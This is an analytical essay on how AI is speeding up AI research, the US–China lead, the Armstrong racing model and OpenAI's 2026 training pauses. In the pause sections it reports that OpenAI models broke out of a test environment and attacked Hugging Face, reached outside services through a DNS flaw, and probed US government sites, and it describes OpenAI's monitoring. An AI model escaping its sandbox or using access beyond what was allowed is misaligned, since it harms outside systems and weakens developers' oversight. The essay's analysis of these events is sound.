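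Anthropic's earlier public statements about its speed were, if anything, too modest, even though a company about to sell shares might want to look fast. In an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

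Other figures show how much laboratories use AI, though not how much it helps them. Anthropic says that Claude "led" more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Both figures come from *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a widely followed podcast.

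Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a fourfold gain reported that spring. METR's later findings make large gains more believable, but they don't show that the earlier reports were accurate.

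The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump in the spring, when Mythos appeared. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### How strong the loop is

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the Anthropic study, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to have doubled in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The calculation has three steps.

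1. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because some of the acceleration may have other causes.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute for experiments, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
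3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes more and more labour, and after several months the necessary boost might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, given what METR found about staff surveys.

Cotra warns in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But the same calculation gives a reason for doubt, because a roughly tenfold boost to labour has only doubled the pace of progress, and further doublings would require even more labour. AI has to keep getting much better at research just to maintain the new pace.

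Experiments could limit research more than the square-root formula suggests, because the formula assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute. If the only way to test a new training method is to run it on thousands of chips for a month, a million AI researchers will still have to wait for the chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

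In November, Patel said these developments had changed his mind. He had described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" in his post *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. AI recently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, although the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that current models can generate powerful new questions. Patel thinks AI research depends less on new questions than mathematics does, because a laboratory mostly needs methods that work. Persistence and wide reading may be enough to find many of them.

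The analogy seems to be stronger evidence that AI will have useful ideas than that laboratories will be able to test them quickly. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also accepts some of the sceptics' points, including that current models' inability to learn as people do limits them in ordinary office work.

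In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop would continue more than he doubts that it could start. He questions whether AI can keep making research far more productive when compute is fixed and data is roughly fixed. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who also took part in the discussion, puts that chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

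Erdil has also shortened his forecast since a 2025 interview with Patel, when he expected AGI to take another three decades. The evidence that one company's pace has doubled now seems fairly good, but a year of faster progress is too short to show whether it will keep doubling. Even Erdil's 20% is high enough that neither government can reasonably ignore the possibility.

### Would faster research help the United States more?

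Automated research should favour countries with many chips, because automated researchers run on chips. By Cotra's formula, a Chinese laboratory with as many skilled people as an American rival but a tenth of the compute for experiments makes discoveries at √0.1, or 32%, of its rival's speed. If AI replaced the people in both laboratories, and each could run automated researchers in proportion to its compute, the Chinese laboratory would have a tenth of its rival's researchers as well as a tenth of its compute, and would work at 10% of its rival's speed.

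China's many talented young engineers would therefore count for less. About a third of the compute coming online this year is for two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Those companies can also use their models for research before anyone else has access to them.

However, Chinese laboratories also have AI systems that can do research. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests the writing of efficient programs for GPUs. More efficient programs let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, which is especially useful when chips are scarce. New methods also continue to spread, although American companies now guard them more closely.

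If Chinese models are four or five months behind, Chinese laboratories may reach the same stage of automation four or five months later. If they reach every stage that late, the lag stays the same however fast the leader moves. In AISI's hacking tests, the Chinese lag stayed roughly the same between July and autumn 2026, when Anthropic's progress had already sped up. This is weak evidence for a steady lag, because it covers only one skill over a few months.

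Automating AI research will probably increase the American lead in capability more than the lead in months. It would also increase the lead in months if Chinese laboratories had good automated researchers but too few chips to run them.

### A model of racing and safety

The leader could also choose to slow down. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of when the leader would do so in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

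Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e = 1, a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and if e = 0, it doesn't care who wins.

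Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore cut its precautions and win whenever

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

If the leader's lead, Δ, is larger than e, it can be completely safe. Otherwise, its safety level can be at most Δ/e.

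| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.6, and e = 1. Teams that know neither team's capability choose a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The lead averages 0.2, and if teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to 80%. Teams that know they are nearly level give up almost all their precautions, which outweighs the extra care taken by teams that know they are far ahead.

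If full precautions would take a year and the leader is four months ahead, its lead in the model, Δ, is one third. With maximum enmity, the leader would spend its whole four-month lead on precautions.

Real races are less stark than this model, in which there is a single finish line, the winner takes everything, and safety work only slows a team down. Customers pay for reliable AI systems, so some safety work helps a company compete. A company that doesn't believe in the danger may also take no precautions, however large its lead is.

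The model is still useful because it focuses on the lead over the nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, not Chinese companies. If Anthropic alone paused for two months, it would probably lose first place to another American company well before China caught up. The United States can use its national lead for safety only if its leading companies slow down together.

### OpenAI's pauses

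OpenAI interrupted its work three times in the second half of 2026.

| Interruption | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 20 September – 1 October | Training of the most advanced models | 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | At most about seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra |

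The August announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. SmarterX reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI also introduced automatic monitoring. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert, they must pause the run immediately, according to Fortune (2026).

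Experimental models caused the September pause by reaching outside services through a flaw in how computers look up internet addresses, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

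The two training pauses add up to 25 days. Chinese flagship models were about two to six months behind at release, so the pauses were equal to between a seventh and two fifths of that lead. OpenAI probably lost less time than that, because its other work continued. Pausing can also slow followers, since they can't learn from a new model's answers until it exists.

The pauses did not noticeably reduce the American lead, because Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and kept going. But Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's best model on one index in October, which might not have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule.

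Repeated pauses would shorten a lead further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. If a company with a four-month lead lost 25 days every quarter while its follower did not slow down, its lead would be gone in about 15 months.

Permanent safeguards can set a company back less than pauses do. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. Even if monitoring raised OpenAI's total computing needs by 20%, the company would fall back only about 20 days at the middle growth rates used earlier. It would lose those days once, rather than every quarter.

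### Does a lead buy time for safety?

A leader that is months ahead can hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks and still be ahead, while a company with no lead risks losing its customers if it does the same. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called OpenAI's decision to shelve its model one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour.

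Some researchers want to use much more of the lead this way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his proposal to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. A pause limited to algorithms would preserve the US advantage in compute, which Chinese laboratories cannot copy by reading papers or distilling models. But the pause would give those laboratories time to learn the methods they lack.

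The opposing view is that leaders always use a lead to go faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September. Two months later, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases or pausing some work, but that neither was stopping; the companies prefer to call this "pacing".

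Amodei's position isn't necessarily hypocritical, because if Anthropic expects its rivals to continue, slowing down alone might lose it first place without making the world much safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to see the same problem. He told staff in September that OpenAI might pause voluntarily in coordination with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the companies might struggle to agree. OpenAI was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which may have made a pause in training less painful.

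Competition with China can be an argument against slowing AI development, whatever the size of the US lead. Slowing down could lose a small lead, while politicians can take a large one as proof that the current approach works. President Trump did this in September when he said that the country was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes".

The events of 2026 support a position between the two. OpenAI spent weeks adding monitoring and cutting its training systems off from the internet, so companies do not always use a lead to move faster. But no leading company gave up anything close to the whole American lead over China.

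### Could the two countries slow down together?

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI when they met in September 2026. Condon reports that they agreed to share information on its dangers and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Neither promise limits how fast the two countries may train models, and Trump later ruled out slowing AI development.

China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also for limits on the risks and a global framework for governing AI. Shortly before the summit, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a list of dangers that included cyberattacks, data leaks and political rumours spread with faked video. ABC News reports that he named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software.

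Chen warns mostly about what hostile people and countries could do with AI, while Christiano and Kokotajlo worry more about people losing control of it. Both concerns include hacking, so the US and China may find it easier to exchange warnings about dangerous cyber capabilities than to agree on a limit on how fast they develop AI.

American companies have asked for more ambitious measures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to act together, backed by governments that monitor progress and encourage international cooperation. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

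Who gains from an agreement would depend on its form. If both countries paused development for six months, the United States would keep its lead, so China might see the deal as a way to keep it in second place. If they agreed to a ceiling on capability instead, Chinese laboratories would reach it a few months after American ones, and the lead would disappear. American politicians who value the lead would find that hard to accept, although a lead matters much less if nobody can use it to gain a decisive advantage.

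In the Armstrong model, an agreement helps by reducing enmity. If each country expected to share in the benefits of the other's success, the leader could take more safety precautions with the same lead. The model also gives a reason for caution about which information the countries exchange. Learning about each other's dangerous incidents could make both more careful, but they could both hurry if they found out they were almost level.

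Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon an explosion might come, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a treaty. The chip controls make this difficult. They have probably preserved the American lead in compute, and in the model a larger lead allows more precautions, but they also increase enmity, which leads to fewer precautions. Washington tightened the controls again two months after the summit.

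Each side would also have to trust the other not to train models in secret. Satellite images can show large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing, and better algorithms are even easier to hide.

Faster research would make it more rewarding to cheat on an agreement to pause. Three months of secret work would multiply a country's effective compute by 1.9 if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, and by 3.5 if that growth took only six months. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if the two countries reached it before AI did most of the research. But the two governments may not want one until the danger is more obvious.
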